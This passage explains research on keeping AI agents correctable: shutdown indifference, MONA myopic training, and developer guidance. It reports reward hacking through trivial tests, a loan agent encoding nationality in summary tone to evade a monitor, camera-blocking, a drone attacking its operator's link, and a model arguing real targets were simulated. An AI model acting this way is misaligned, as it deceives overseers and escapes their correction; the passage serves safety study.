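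Indifference also doesn't automatically pass to anything the system creates, because an indifferent agent has no particular reason to give its helper the same compensating term. Soares and colleagues required that an agent build only helpers that also obey the shutdown button, and *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that none of their designs met this requirement. In 2015 the problem concerned hypothetical machines that rewrite themselves, but agents now commonly hand parts of a task to other agents.

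Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. A radio link is a poor substitute because, if the robot is already certain that the signal will fail, there are no futures in which it holds, and the average in the formula is undefined. He also doubted that people could sort possible futures into the right groups, and thought it potentially dangerous to leave the sorting to the system.

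Even so, indifference has an advantage over penalties. Soares and colleagues object to penalising each kind of interference because this gives the agent a reason to look for a kind the penalty omits. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, penalised for killing its operator, destroyed the communications tower instead. The compensating term covers that case too, because it applies however contact is lost.

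A language model has no valuation of outcomes that an engineer can edit directly. The nearest equivalent is to apply the term to the training score, which works only for hours that somebody has correctly marked as covered by the exception.

### Training on foresight

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the turn behind the racks gets credit for deliveries made half an hour later. The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose cuts this connection. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, trains each step only on what it earns at once plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

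choose a to maximise rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The plan can still be long, but the foresight behind it has to come from the overseer.

Suppose a dispatcher rates each route the robot picks by estimating deliveries per hour from its length, giving the ordinary route 10 and the one behind the racks 9.4. Ordinary training compares 10.08 with 11.08, so the robot learns to go behind the racks. MONA compares 10 with 9.4, so the robot keeps to the ordinary route. The method's main attraction is that the dispatcher never has to find out that the racks block radio, whereas every penalty in the payoff condition needs somebody to detect the interference.

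Farquhar and colleagues prove a matching result using Everitt and colleagues' path test. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later situation or reward. The robot therefore still gains approval by making a bad route look good to the dispatcher.

The MONA paper tested its training method in three settings, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent, trained on the same rewards, scored lower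 on its own tests but higher on a separate set that the agents never saw.

In another setting, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, yet a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers swapped the nationality.

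The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still used the tone. The model seems to have avoided mentioning nationality before any training.

In Camera Dropbox, the MONA agent never blocked the camera and played as intended 99.9% of the time, according to Heath's figures. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. The approval in that game came from a perfect player's estimates, which no real dispatcher has. When the researchers added noise to the estimates, the agent did worse at the task, though some planning horizons still gave good play without blocking. Longer horizons, which bring the method closer to ordinary training, made blocking more common.

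### What foresight costs, and where it fails

An agent trained this way will miss good plans that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a mistake until the game showed that it was brilliant, and an overseer who shared their view would have marked it down. The loan agent also got a lower measured score, although in that case the company should want to accept the loss. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, so the method isn't limited to imitation. Even so, in early 2025 the researchers thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and should rely on better monitoring first.

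The approval must not depend on results. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing it on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and nationality came back into the summaries because their tone influenced the frozen copy too. The same mistake could easily happen in the warehouse. A conscientious dispatcher who looks up last month's figures will see 11.08 deliveries an hour for the route behind the racks, rate that route higher and restore the whole incentive without knowing why the figures are good. An operator who does know why, and likes the extra deliveries, can approve the detour on purpose, because MONA limits the robot and doesn't change the operator's incentives.

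The method also does nothing about gains that take a single step. If one action both records a lost signal and enters the aisle, the gain is immediate, and the robot can learn to take that action unless the overseer marks it down. The same is true of treating the overseer's silence as a lost signal. The method therefore suits triggers that take several steps to set up, such as the detour, while dealing with the false log entry still requires the broker's connection notices.

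Heath later ran an independent test of the part that is hardest in practice, getting the approval signal. He replaced the perfect estimates in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, trained on examples to predict intended play and camera-blocking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns against reading this as success. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly did a single run for each setting. Longer training could produce a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

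Some current training already has part of this protection. *MONA three month later*, an update on the project, notes that developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of individual responses, which is close to MONA with the shortest possible horizon. Training an agent on the final result of a long task loses this protection, and agents doing long tasks are the most likely to run into exceptions.

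### Written guidance for the model

Developers also tell their models directly what to do. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, covers cases where an agent meets an obstacle such as a refused permission or a delayed confirmation. It says Claude should watch for motivated reasoning towards finishing the task, and be especially slow to conclude that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real and lean towards caution. It can report that it can't do the task as specified, which is much better than getting around a safeguard.

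When nobody is available to approve an action, Claude's constitution suggests that Claude keep working rather than simply stop, since waiting wastes time. Claude can find a way to put the question to a person, make choices that are easy to see and reverse, and do other work in the meantime. The constitution calls for the most caution just before a destructive action.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guide to how its models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed beforehand. The scope sets out the agent's permitted goals and side effects and the points at which it must pause for approval. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new one. An approval that expires is a good default, because the agent may then do less if its overseer doesn't respond.

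The advice to consider the stakes if the situation were real works better if the model leaves its own confidence out of the calculation. Suppose an action would gain an agent 2 but cause harm of 100 in a real system. If the agent is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, the expected harm is 5, which outweighs the gain even though the agent is probably right. But if the agent argues itself up to 99%, the expected harm falls to 1 and it goes ahead.

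Some evidence suggests that instructions of this kind help, though it comes from tests with different wording and models. In Matter's tests, a direct ban on fake packages worked much better than a general policy against cheating. Both developers' documents are closer to the general policy, because they have to cover every kind of work. Khursheed and colleagues found that putting a constitution back into the prompt undid only part of the damage from training.

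In the same year that Anthropic published its constitution, one of its Claude models argued that real targets were simulated, which is the conclusion the document warns about. This shows that the guidance isn't sufficient, but not that it is useless, because nobody knows how often the model would have reached that conclusion without it. Dai and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint, and recommend placing a separate decision process around the model. For an agent that needs approval before deleting files, this could be an access key that works only after a person has approved the deletion, so the agent couldn't delete the files without approval even if it convinced itself that an exception applied.
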